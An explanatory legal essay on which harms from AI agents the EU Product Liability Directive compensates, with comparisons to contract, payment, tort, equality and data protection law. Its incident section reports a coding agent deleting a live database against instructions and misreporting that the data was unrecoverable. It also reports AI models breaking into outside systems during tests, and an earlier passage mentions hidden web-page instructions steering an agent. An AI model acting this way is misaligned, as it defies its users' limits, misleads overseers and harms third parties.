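# Which harms from AI agents the EU Product Liability Directive does not compensate

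## What the Directive compensates and where its list of damage ends

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for the harm their defective products cause. In the European Union, the rules come from a directive, a kind of law that each Member State must write into its own statutes. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), officially Directive (EU) 2024/2853 and below "the Directive", replaces the 1985 version for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It keeps the older law's central principle of no-fault liability, under which an injured person who proves that a defect in a product caused damage need not prove that anyone was careless. The main change is that software, including AI systems, now expressly counts as a product. But manufacturers owe compensation only for the types of damage on a short, closed list, which leaves out many of the harms AI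 agents can cause.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as buying products, sending messages, deleting files or running code, with little or no human approval of each step. While a chatbot might only recommend a flight, an agent can book it, so it could spend the user's money on a flight in the wrong month before anyone checks.

### What a claimant has to prove

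Under Article 10, the claimant must prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them. If an owner asked a household agent to free up space on a laptop and it deleted ten years of family photographs, the owner would have to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect, that the photographs are gone, and that the lack of safety caused the loss. It would not matter whether the developer had tested the agent carefully.

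Proving a defect in a machine-learning system could be hopeless for a private individual, so the Directive makes proof easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer does not comply, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that very damage, or if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Under recital 48, part of the introductory text that guides interpretation of the articles, a claimant does not have to explain an AI system's particular characteristics to get this relief. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions. None of them concerns the damage, so they do not help a claimant whose type of loss the Directive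 does not compensate.

The usual defendant is the manufacturer, a term that covers the software's developer and any company that puts its own name or trademark on somebody else's agent. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article in the French AI trade press, such a company is liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the Union under Article 8.

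### Software as a product, and defect as a lack of safety

Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses, that under the old law people disputed whether software was a product. The new definition of "product" explicitly includes software. Under recital 13, software counts as a product whether it is stored on the user's device, runs in the cloud or is supplied as a subscription service. This matters for agents because many of them run on the developer's servers and the user never holds a copy.

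The Directive does not treat information as a product, and the recital gives as examples the content of media files and e-books, and mere source code. An agent does most of its harm by running, so this exception should rarely help its developer. It might help where the agent only produced a mistaken text and a person then acted on it, but the courts will have to decide which cases qualify. The Directive also excludes free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial agent, the company is liable for defects in the software, not the volunteers who wrote it.

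"Defective" has a narrower meaning in the Directive than in ordinary speech. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Its fitness for use is not part of the test (recital 30). An agent that writes clumsy emails may well breach the contract of sale, but the clumsy writing does not make it defective. Nor can a claimant prove a defect merely by showing that a competitor offers a better agent.

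Several of the factors that courts must weigh are particularly relevant to agents: the uses that the maker could reasonably foresee, any ability to go on learning after the sale, the effect of other products connected to this one, and cybersecurity. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for behaviour that causes harm, so it is not a defence on its own that nobody told the agent to act as it did. A warning in the terms of use does not make an unsafe agent safe either. The manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although Member States may withhold this defence for certain kinds of product.

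The Directive treats outside interference similarly. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page that lead an agent to wipe its owner's disk. If the vulnerability made the agent defective, the attacker's role does not reduce the manufacturer's liability under Article 13. The owner's negligence can reduce it, such as failing to install an update that would have prevented the attack.

### The two steps of Article 6

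Compensation then turns on Article 6, which works in two steps. The first is to find a listed type of damage. The right to compensation exists, in the words of Article 6(1), "in respect of only the following types of damage":

- death or personal injury, which includes psychological harm if it is medically recognised;
- damage to property, or its destruction, with exceptions;
- destruction or corruption of data, unless the data serve professional purposes.

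The word "only" closes the list. A court cannot add a fourth type because the agent's error was gross or the loss ruinous.

The second step is to identify the losses that followed from the listed damage. Article 6(2) covers all the resulting material losses, such as medical bills, lost income or the cost of recovering files. It also covers non-material losses such as pain and suffering, to the extent that national law compensates them. The sums will differ from country to country because Member States keep their own rules for calculating them.

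Whether a financial loss is recoverable therefore depends on whether it results from damage the Directive covers. Suppose a defective agent that controls a home's heating lets the pipes freeze, and the water ruins the floor. This is damage to property, so the owner can recover the cost of the repair and, as a consequential loss, the bill for a week in a hotel. Now suppose the agent keeps the pipes from freezing but mistakenly books a non-refundable week in the same hotel. The owner has the same hotel bill, but the claim fails at the first step because the bill is now a pure economic loss.

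Less obviously, the Directive may also cover financial losses that follow from the destruction of data. If an agent deletes private records that its owner needed for a tax return, and the owner pays a penalty for filing late, the penalty appears to fit the Directive's wording as a material loss resulting from that destruction. It is hard to predict how indirect a loss national courts will accept.

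Recital 24 gives three examples of harms outside the Directive: pure economic loss (which many legal systems restrict anyway, for fear of unlimited claims), privacy infringements and discrimination. These "should not by themselves trigger liability". The word "only" in Article 6 excludes every harm that the article does not list, so damage to reputation, for example, is excluded even though the recital does not mention it. The words "by themselves" leave room for claims over further harm, so if an agent's discriminatory decision leads to a medically recognised illness, the illness can support a claim even though the discrimination could not.

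The Directive's provision on data does not cover leaks. Recital 20 distinguishes the destruction and corruption of data from leaks and breaches of data protection rules, and the Directive leaves compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation unchanged. An agent that deletes a private diary therefore causes listed damage, but one that emails the diary to the owner's colleagues does not, even though most people would probably consider the email worse.

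### Limits inside the list

Under Article 5, only a natural person (a human being, not a company) can claim as the injured person, even when the harm is of a listed type. An insurer that has taken over a victim's rights or a body that acts for a group of victims may sue in the victims' place, but only for damage that a natural person suffered.

The purpose for which that person used the property or the data also matters, and the legislature set a different test for each:

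| The owner's use | Property, such as a laptop | Data, such as the files on it |
|---|---|---|
| Private only | Covered | Covered |
| Private and professional | Covered | Not covered |
| Professional only | Not covered | Not covered |

The Directive does not cover damage to property if the owner uses it exclusively for work. Property with mixed use is covered because people increasingly use the same things for work and private purposes (recital 25). Damage to data is excluded if the data are used for work at all, to avoid the risk of "litigation in an excessive number of cases" (recital 22).

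The difference matters to freelancers, such as a translator who uses one laptop for both work and private life. If a defective agent overheats the laptop and destroys it, the translator can claim for it. If the agent wipes the disk instead, the translator can claim for the holiday photographs but not for the clients' manuscripts. An address book containing both friends and clients is also excluded, even if the translator mostly uses it privately. The Directive does not specify whether a court should assess a disk file by file or as a whole. Assessing each file separately seems closer to the text, which refers to how people use the data rather than where they are stored.

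The Directive also excludes damage to the defective product itself. If an agent corrupts its own program and stops working, contract law governs any claim for the wasted subscription. Damage to a larger product is also excluded if its manufacturer built the defective component into it. A driver whose car crashes because of the carmaker's own defective driving software can claim for a broken leg and a crushed suitcase, but not for the car. If the driver had installed another company's software without the carmaker's involvement or consent, the car would count as damaged property. This exclusion appears in the part of Article 6 on property but not in the part on data, so private files that a user stores inside an agent's own service should qualify for compensation, even though the agent itself does not.

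Under recital 20, the loss of data may cause no material loss to compensate if the owner has a back-up, can download the files again, or gets them back from the provider at no cost. A provider can therefore reduce the compensation it owes by keeping better back-ups.

Within these limits, the protection is strong. Januschewsky notes that the new law drops the old 500-euro deductible for property damage, so small claims can be compensated in full. Article 15 bars manufacturers from limiting or excluding their liability by contract, and Member States may not cap it. If an agent's terms of use disclaim all responsibility, that clause has no effect on a claim for deleted family photographs. It may still have some effect on a claim for a mistaken purchase, because that claim has to rest on other law.

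### Two incidents measured against the list

Two well-known events show how these limits combine. Both took place before 9 December 2026, so the Directive does not govern them, but we can ask how it would apply if the same events happened after that date.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, whose service lets people build applications by describing them. By his account on X, the agent deleted a live database of executives and companies although he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable. Lemkin at first believed the agent's messages that the data could not be recovered, but then found that restoring an earlier version worked.

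A court might well find such an agent defective, since people are entitled to expect a coding tool to leave live data alone when its user has told it to. But the claim would still fail. If the database belonged to a company, the company could not claim because it is not a natural person. If Lemkin sued personally, the claim would fail because the records were used for business. The data was also recovered, so there was perhaps little material loss. If the same agent deleted a family archive that a hobbyist kept in an application built with it, and there was no back-up, the hobbyist would have a much stronger claim.

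Break-ins by AI models in 2026 raise a further difficulty. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where other programmers could download it. Meta and Google confirmed similar intrusions into companies' systems by their own models (CNN, August 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*; The Indian Express, September 2026, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

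Companies whose systems the models entered have no claim under the Directive, whatever they spent on repairing their defences. A private individual might have one, such as a hobby programmer who lost personal files after downloading a malicious package. But under Article 11(1)(a), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A company places a product on the market when, as part of its business, it first supplies the product to anyone in the Union to distribute, consume or use, even for free, and a developer that tests an unreleased model in-house has not supplied it to anyone.

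"Putting into service" is harder to judge. It means a product's first use in the Union as part of a commercial activity, if nobody has already placed the product on the market. The Directive also counts a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. A claimant could therefore argue that a commercial developer puts a product into service by testing it in the Union. The developer would answer that testing comes before putting into service, and that a test on servers in California is not a use in the Union. This defence looks much weaker if European customers already had access to the model under test. No court has ruled on these questions. In the podcast discussion *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) introduces harm during testing and before commercial deployment as part of the current European debate over who should be responsible.

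### What Member States may and may not add

Member States cannot lengthen the list in Article 6 on their own. Article 3 forbids them to keep or introduce rules that diverge from the Directive, whether stricter or more lenient, unless the Directive itself allows it. This approach, known as full harmonisation, is meant to give manufacturers the same product liability throughout the single market. A country that added discrimination or mistaken purchases to its version of Article 6 would defeat that purpose.

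A victim may still be compensated for the same harm by another route. Articles 2(4) and 6(3) preserve claims in contract, claims under data protection law, and non-contractual claims on grounds other than the defectiveness of a product. Fault-based liability is the most general of these. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but it later withdrew the proposal. Some national rules that impose liability without fault can also remain, and Recital 9 gives the example of operators' strict liability for damage from genetically modified organisms. By analogy, a Member State could probably make businesses that operate AI agents liable without fault, as long as the liability attached to the operation of the agent and did not depend on a defect in it.

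The Court of Justice of the European Union has not decided whether a Member State may copy the Directive's whole no-fault scheme for harms that the new list leaves out. In *Moteurs Leroy Somer* (2009), it held that France could let victims recover for damage to property used for work by proving only damage, defect and causal link, because the 1985 directive did not cover such property and had not harmonised that field. The same reasoning might apply to the new Directive. The opposing argument is that the new Article 6 expressly confines compensation to the listed types of damage, and that the Directive preserves only claims on grounds "other than the defectiveness of a product".

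### When the new rules apply

The Directive has been in force since 8 December 2024, and Member States have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Which law applies depends on when the product reached the market, not on when an accident happens. The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, as stated in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), a summary of the final act. The 1985 directive continues to govern products from before that date. Read literally, this leaves a product launched on 9 December 2026 under neither directive.

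The cut-off date may matter less for agents than for products that rarely change after sale, because developers keep changing agents. Under recital 40, if an update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the modified product counts as newly made available at that moment. An agent first sold in the summer of 2026 could therefore come under the new rules through an update in 2027. Routine updates would not have this effect. Unless a more specific safety rule applies, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard.

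Germany has passed its law implementing the Directive. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), went before the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, in January 2026. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026), a notice on the parliament's website, shows that the Bundestag scheduled its final vote for 8 October. Januschewsky reports that the Bundestag passed the law that day and that the text appeared in the federal law gazette on 27 October.

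Austria is late in transposing the Directive. Its justice ministry sent a draft (151/ME) to parliament on 23 October 2026, and the consultation closed on 12 November. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Januschewsky found neither a government bill nor a vote on the parliament's website. The draft would replace the Austrian product liability act of 1988 altogether. It would apply to products that reach the market after 8 December, which would close the one-day gap.

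Until Austria transposes the Directive, a victim there cannot rely on the Directive itself against a software company, because the Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that an untransposed directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties. Austrian courts must read their existing law in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows. That may not be enough for someone who has lost private files, because compensation for data is new in the Directive.

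## Money lost through an agent's errors

The Directive compensates consequential loss, which follows from a listed type of damage (injury, damaged property or destroyed data), but not pure economic loss, which follows from none of these. If a defective agent controls a kitchen robot that scalds its owner, and the owner stays home for two weeks and loses €1,500 in wages, the owner can claim the wages because Recital 20 names lost income among the losses that follow from an injury. If the same owner loses €1,500 because the agent sells the wrong shares, the owner cannot claim the money under the Directive, even with clear proof of a serious defect.

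### Why product liability leaves out lost money

The oldest worry about liability for financial loss is the number of claims. An exploding boiler injures the people near it, but a financial loss can spread through chains of contracts to people nobody had in mind. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a New York case about a careless auditor, the judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), an article from the law firm Clyde & Co, gives a modern example in which a retailer's AI system underestimates Christmas demand, the retailer loses millions in sales, and its shareholders complain that it misinformed the market.

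The worry about open-ended liability is less relevant to a consumer's claim against the maker of their own agent. The maker knows who its users are, and a user can rarely lose much more than the money and credit the agent can access. The worry is more relevant to claims by outsiders. If thousands of agents built on one model sell the same share on the same morning, everyone else who holds that share loses money too, and a legislature might reasonably refuse to allow their claims. Total liability to users could still be large, because a defect in a widely used model can affect thousands of them at once, as Clyde & Co points out to insurers. But that is equally true of an agent that deletes photographs, and the Directive makes manufacturers pay for that loss without any cap.

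The other standard reason is that people should deal with financial risk by contract, where they can put a price on it. English law largely follows this approach. According to Clyde & Co, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges, lawyers and industry experts, concluded in July 2026 that contracts will settle most disputes over losses from AI, with the law of negligence as the fallback. Consumers who click "accept" on standard terms do not negotiate warranties and indemnities as companies can.

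This objection does not defeat a stronger version of the contract argument, which is that users risk very different sums. One subscriber lets an agent order groceries and another lets it trade with €200,000, perhaps for the same monthly fee. If the developer had to cover every loss, the fee would rise for both, and the first would be helping to pay for the second's losses. The developer could instead limit its liability to a low amount for everyone and charge more for a higher limit, but Article 15 bars such limits. Adding financial loss to the list of compensable damage without changing Article 15 would therefore rule out the most obvious way to price the risk.

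Some economists object to compensating such losses because they are often somebody else's gain. William Bishop argued in *Economic Loss in Tort* (1982) that the law has less reason to deter transfers of wealth than its destruction. Whoever bought the mistakenly sold shares cheaply gained roughly what the seller lost, whereas the value of a flooded floor is lost to everyone. This may be right about total wealth, but the seller is still left with a loss.

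The Directive's test of a defect is also hard to apply to agents that trade shares. A court can work out how safe a heater ought to be, but it is much harder to say how good a trade people are entitled to expect, because shares also fall after sensible decisions. A manufacturer liable for every losing trade would be insuring its customers against the market. This difficulty does not arise when an agent buys two washing machines instead of one. The case for the exclusion is therefore much stronger for poor judgement in risky decisions than for plain errors of execution, but Article 6 treats both alike.

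### Purchases, trades, deadlines, taxes and fraud

The Directive does not ordinarily cover any of the common financial errors. It can cover each of them if the error also causes a type of damage the Directive lists, though some errors would do so only in unusual circumstances.

| The agent's error | Ordinary result | Facts that could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the wrong product, or buys it twice | Not covered | It orders the wrong medicine, and the user takes it and falls ill |
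| Makes a bad trade | Not covered | Hardly any |
| Misses a deadline | Not covered | It fails to renew a prescription, and the patient's health suffers |
| Files a wrong tax return | Not covered | It overwrites the user's correct private records |
| Pays a fraudster | Not covered | The fraudster also gets it to wipe private files |

The tax return comes closest to a loss the directive covers. An agent that adds up the figures wrongly and files the result has produced an incorrect new document, but it has not corrupted existing data. If it first replaces correct figures in the owner's household accounts with wrong ones, it has corrupted the accounts, and the owner can recover the cost of restoring them. The owner could then argue that the corruption led to a penalty for the wrong return. The manufacturer would answer that the penalty resulted from filing the return.

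The Directive's other rules help little when the loss is not a type of damage it lists. For example, under one rule, an attacker's role does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. This does not help the victim if an attacker talks the agent into paying a false invoice, because the manufacturer is not liable for the lost money under the Directive.

An early dispute over trading losses was a contract dispute from the start. In 2017 VWM, an investor, signed an agreement with Tyndaris, an investment manager in Monaco, to have an AI system called the K1 supercomputer trade on its behalf. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), which draws on the parties' court papers, explains that VWM wanted no human intervention, to remove emotion and bias. The system read news and social media to predict market sentiment, and set its own stop-losses, the prices at which a fund sells to limit its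 losses. Live trading began in December 2017. VWM lost about $22 million, including $20 million on 14 February 2018, and demanded that trading stop.

Tyndaris sued in the English High Court for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for its losses, arguing that Tyndaris had misrepresented what the system could do. The two sides disagreed about how much testing Tyndaris had done, whether it had the expertise to run the system, and how much a prudent manager would have intervened. Simmons & Simmons expected that blaming the system's independent decisions would not impress a court. The parties settled before any judgment. Montagnani, Najjar and Davola (2024), in *The EU Regulatory approach(es) to AI liability*, call this unfortunate for the development of tort law, but a judgment might have clarified less about tort than they hoped, because much of the dispute concerned the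 contract and the sales pitch. Under the Directive, VWM would have had no claim, both because it was a company and because its loss was purely economic.

### One night, five errors

An invented example shows how the limits work together. A consumer who does some freelance work leaves an agent running overnight with access to email, files, household appliances, a payment card and a brokerage account. By morning it has done the following:

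| What the agent did | Loss | Listed type of damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Booked the wrong flights | €900 | No, pure economic loss |
| Deleted private photographs | €400 to recover them | Yes, data |
| Deleted freelance invoices | €600 to rebuild them | No, professional data |
| Switched off a freezer | €200 of food | Yes, property |
| Sold shares at a loss | €3,000 | No, pure economic loss |

Only €600 of the €5,100 is a type of damage the Directive lists. The consumer cannot use that damage to recover the rest, because the share sale did not result from the thawed food, even if one faulty update caused both.

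The €600 is not certain either. The consumer must still prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused each loss, although the presumptions may help. A log of the deletion might be enough to prove this for the photographs. For the freezer, the manufacturer could blame a power cut or an ambiguous instruction to save electricity.

### Crypto-assets at the boundary

Crypto-assets are hard to classify under Article 6 because their owner's control over them depends on data. A private key is a secret number that lets its holder move assets recorded on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. No court has yet applied Article 6 to crypto-assets, so what follows is an inference from its wording.

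If an agent sends cryptocurrency to the wrong address, it destroys no data. The ledger accurately records the transfer, and the owner's key still works, though it now controls fewer coins. Some legal systems treat crypto-assets as property, but the claim would still fail because Article 6 requires damage or destruction. The coins are intact in somebody else's hands, so the loss is purely economic.

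If the agent deletes the only copy of the key while clearing disk space, it destroys data, and the owner can no longer access the coins. Recital 23 calls for full compensation for all material losses that result from such destruction, so on a plain reading an owner who loses access to €50,000 in coins could claim €50,000. The owner would get nothing if the agent had instead sent the coins to a stranger.

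A manufacturer could object that the legislature had in mind the cost of restoring files, which recital 20 mentions, and that the value of the coins is really an economic loss. But the recital introduces restoration costs with the word "including", which suggests that other losses count too. The manufacturer's better argument is that the owner had no back-up. Keeping the only key to €50,000 in one place may well be negligent, and a court could reduce the award for it under Article 13. If the owner used the key for business, the claim fails entirely. Private investment should not defeat the claim, judging by *Petruchová* (2019), in which the Court of Justice held that an individual who traded currencies could still be a consumer for the purposes of court jurisdiction.

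An agent may send coins to a mistyped address that belongs to nobody, and then no one can move them again. The owner loses as much as if the key had been lost, but the data is all intact. The owner would have to persuade a court that the coins are property and that putting them permanently out of reach destroys them. If an agent reveals the key to a thief, the harm is a leak, which is not on the directive's list of compensable damage.

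The EU's 2023 regulation on crypto-assets makes a company that holds customers' keys liable for losses attributable to the company, up to the coins' market value. This covers a customer whose key is lost by the company's own systems, but is unlikely to cover one whose agent gives a valid order to send the coins away.

### Contract and consumer law

The consumer in the example has still not recovered the €4,500 lost on the flights, the invoices and the shares. The most obvious claim is under the contract with whoever sold the agent. Directive (EU) 2019/770 on digital content and digital services requires the seller to supply software that matches the contract and performs as consumers can reasonably expect. An agent that sells shares when asked to tidy a calendar does not meet that standard. Where the service is continuous, as with most subscriptions, the seller has to prove that it worked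 properly during the period of supply, and the contract cannot take away any of these rights.

The remedies in the 2019 directive concern only the service itself. The consumer can have the fault corrected, pay less, or end the contract, but a discount on a €20 subscription would cover little of a €4,500 loss. The directive leaves damages to national law. Under section 280 of the German Civil Code, a seller who breaches a contract owes damages, including for pure economic loss, unless it shows that it was not at fault. French law generally limits contractual damages to what the parties could have foreseen when they made the contract, but a seller that offers access to brokerage accounts would struggle to argue that a mistaken trade was unforeseeable.

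The seller's terms will often exclude such losses. Under the 1993 directive on unfair terms, a clause that the consumer could not negotiate does not bind the consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties. The directive lists clauses that may be unfair, including those that inappropriately limit the seller's liability for bad performance. The list does not ban these clauses, so a court may have to decide whether each one is unfair.

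The 2019 directive also has gaps in coverage. It excludes financial services, so an agent that a broker supplies as part of its investment service comes under other rules. Member States may decide whether someone who buys software partly for work, such as a freelancer who uses an agent to handle invoices, counts as a consumer. The contract also binds only the seller, which may be a small company that built its product on another company's model and has few assets.

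Sometimes it is easier to undo the transaction. Consumers in the EU can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, so the consumer can return a second washing machine. This right does not cover flights or shares, which account for the biggest losses in the example. If the consumer notices the share sale at breakfast and buys the same shares back, the loss the agent caused is the difference between the sale and repurchase prices, plus fees and any tax, regardless of what the consumer originally paid for the shares.

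### Payment law and the JPMorgan warning

Banks in the United States are discouraging users from expecting refunds for an agent's payments. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan Chase executives warned on an earnings call on 13 October 2026 that customers who let an agent log in as them might be liable for what it does against their wishes. ActuIA goes further, saying that customers who hand over their credentials will bear the losses. The bank's directly quoted words, however, are about access. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*, quotes its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, as refusing to admit "just any outside agent". The article also quotes a spokesperson as saying that the bank supports data sharing through open banking providers if the customer authorises it.

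Other US banks have taken a similar position. Wells Fargo is telling customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that major banks are rewriting their terms to make customers fully liable for an assistant's mistaken transfers. It is uncertain whether those terms will hold, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* think that agents could test the limits of consumer protection law. The banks have some support in Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, which does not treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it, at least until the customer tells the bank to stop. It is debatable whether software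 can be a "person" under this rule.

These warnings are not decisive for accounts in the Union, where the 2015 Payment Services Directive still applies. Parliament and Council agreed on the outline of a replacement in November 2025. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and its contract with a consumer cannot remove or weaken that duty. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The directive does not address AI agents, and the Court of Justice has not decided whether a payer who gives an agent a password consents to everything the agent then does.

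Whether a payment is authorised should depend largely on what the user approved. If the user confirms the amount and the payee on a phone, the payment is authorised even if the agent picked the wrong flight, because consent to a payment does not depend on whether the purchase was the right one. The payment is probably also authorised if the user gave the agent a card and told it to book something suitable. If the user asked only for a list of flights and the agent bought one, there is a real argument that the user did not consent.

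A user who wins that argument may still bear the loss. Account holders must take reasonable steps to keep their credentials safe, and one who breaks this duty intentionally or through gross negligence bears the whole loss. A bank will say that giving an agent a password is a clear example of such a breach. The user can reply that the bank failed to require strong authentication, meaning two independent proofs of identity such as a password and a phone. If it did fail, the user bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently. The user is also in a better position if the agent works through a licensed payment service, because the 2015 directive lets customers use such services and makes the bank refund unauthorised payments made through them.

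A payment to a fraudster is usually authorised in this sense, because the user or the agent meant to send the money, so the right to a refund does not apply. Payment law does not govern the sale of shares. Some firms design their services to avoid the problem. Hong reports that the German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in August 2026, but required users to approve each trade and barred the assistants from making payments or withdrawals. Under that requirement, the consumer in the example would have slept through the approval request and kept the shares. A user who approves a trade without reading the request has a much weaker complaint against anyone.

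### Tort law in Germany and France

A consumer with no useful contract can sue the developer for negligence under tort law. The Directive's disclosure rules and presumptions do not apply to such a claim, and the chance of success varies widely between countries.

Section 823(1) of the German Civil Code protects life, body, health, freedom, property and similar rights, but not wealth as such. The consumer whose agent booked the wrong flights therefore has no claim under it, even if the developer was reckless. Other provisions cover financial loss, but they require intentional harm contrary to public policy or the breach of a statute meant to protect the victim. A claim over the shares is more arguable, because depriving owners of their property can infringe their ownership. But someone who gave the agent access to their brokerage account will struggle to show that the sale was not legally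 their own.

The consumer has a better claim for the invoices under German law than under the Directive. The appeal court in Karlsruhe held in 1995 that deleting files from a disk can infringe the disk owner's property rights, and section 823 has no exception for files used for work. If the developer was careless, the consumer could recover the €600. The claim is harder to make for files on a provider's servers, because the consumer doesn't own the disk.

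France has no such list. Under Articles 1240 and 1241 of its Civil Code, anyone whose fault or negligence harms another must compensate for the harm, including pure economic loss if it is certain and direct. In principle, all €4,500 is recoverable. A victim cannot sue a contractual partner in tort for breaching their contract, so the claim against the seller must be in contract. The developer of the underlying model is often not a party to that contract and can then be sued in tort.

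The consumer would still have to prove the developer's fault, which is hard to do from outside the company. A French judge can order measures to secure evidence before trial. Since 2006, the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, has also allowed third parties to rely on a breach of contract as the fault. If the developer broke its contract with the seller by supplying an unreliable model, the consumer can rely on that breach. But in 2024 the court's commercial chamber held that the contract's limits of liability can also bind the third party, so a cap agreed between the developer and the seller may reduce the consumer's claim.

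## Discrimination, privacy breaches, reputational harm and distress

AI agents can cause non-financial harm, for example by rejecting a job applicant because of bias or sending a friend's secrets to a stranger. The Directive excludes such harm, as it does purely financial loss, but other EU law covers it better. Equality law and data protection law both offer compensation, sometimes on easier terms than the Directive's.

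### An agent that screens applicants

Suppose a company uses an agent to rank job applicants, and the agent puts people with Turkish surnames at the bottom. A rejected applicant has suffered no injury, property damage or data loss, so the claim fails at the outset under Article 6.

If the rejection leads to a certified depression, the applicant has suffered a personal injury. But the applicant must still show that the biased ranking made the agent unsafe, and most people would call it unfair rather than unsafe. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems, might help. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes agents that screen CVs as "high-risk" under the Act, which obliges their developers to check training data for bias. Under the Directive, though, a breach of a safety rule creates a presumption of defect only if the rule was meant to prevent the damage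 the applicant suffered. A developer would argue that rules on bias exist to prevent discrimination. The applicant could reply that the rule on checking training data also mentions health.

Equality law is the more obvious route. Four EU directives, adopted between 2000 and 2006, require Member States to ban discrimination, but the protection depends on the ground and the sector:

| Ground | Jobs | Homes offered to the public |
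|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Protected | Protected |
| Sex | Protected | Protected |
| Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Protected | No protection |
| Income or social background | No protection | No protection |

A letting agency's software could therefore rank wheelchair users last without breaching any of these directives. In 2008 the Commission proposed a law to close the gap, but it needs the consent of every government and has not passed. Some national laws go further. Germany's equality act also covers religion, disability, age and sexual identity in housing, though generally only where the landlord lets more than 50 flats.

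Agents can also disadvantage groups that no legislature has thought to protect, such as people who apply at night. That is lawful unless the pattern puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. An agent that marks down gaps in a CV probably disadvantages women, who take more parental leave. A rejected applicant has no means of finding out whether night-time applicants share a protected characteristic.

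If protected applicants establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, but that refusing to disclose any information may count against the employer. Employers should not be able to escape liability by blaming the software, because the Court held in *Dekker* (1990) that an employer's liability for sex discrimination cannot depend on fault.

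The sums are modest. German law limits compensation for non-material loss to three months' pay if the applicant would not have got the job even without the discrimination. For a job paying €3,000 a month, that is at most €9,000.

### An agent that sends private messages to the wrong person

When an agent forwards private messages to a stranger, the leak itself is not a type of damage listed in the Directive, but its consequences might be. If the messages contain a password and an intruder uses it to delete the victim's photographs, the victim has lost data. If the messages reveal the victim's address to a violent former partner who then attacks them, the victim has suffered personal injury. In either case, the victim must still prove that the defect caused the harm.

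The victim can seek compensation for the leak itself under Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Anyone who suffers material or non-material damage from a breach of the regulation can claim against the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) or a processor that handles data on its behalf.

The regulation does not define non-material damage, so the Court of Justice has had to define it. It began with a case against Österreichische Post, the Austrian postal company, which had used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings. A man it had linked to a party claimed €1,000 for the upset. In 2023 the Court held that a breach of the regulation alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but that damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness to be compensated, as its press release *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not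 give rise to a right* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023) explains.

A later case involved a mistake much like one an agent might make. An employee of Quirin Privatbank, a German bank, meant to tell a job applicant that the bank could not meet his salary expectations, but accidentally sent the message to one of his former colleagues. The applicant said he felt humiliated and feared that the news would spread in his industry. A regional court awarded him €1,000, but an appeal court overturned the award. In *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), the judges held that fear or annoyance can be enough for compensation if the claimant proves the feeling and its negative consequences, and shows that the leak caused them.

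If the bank's agent had sent that message, the bank would be in much the same position. The law presumes the controller is at fault unless the controller proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event, which is hard to do when it chose the software and connected it to its own mail. The amount of compensation does not depend on how badly the controller behaved. For minor harm, the Court of Justice allows a very small award, or even an apology if national law provides for one and it fully compensates for the damage.

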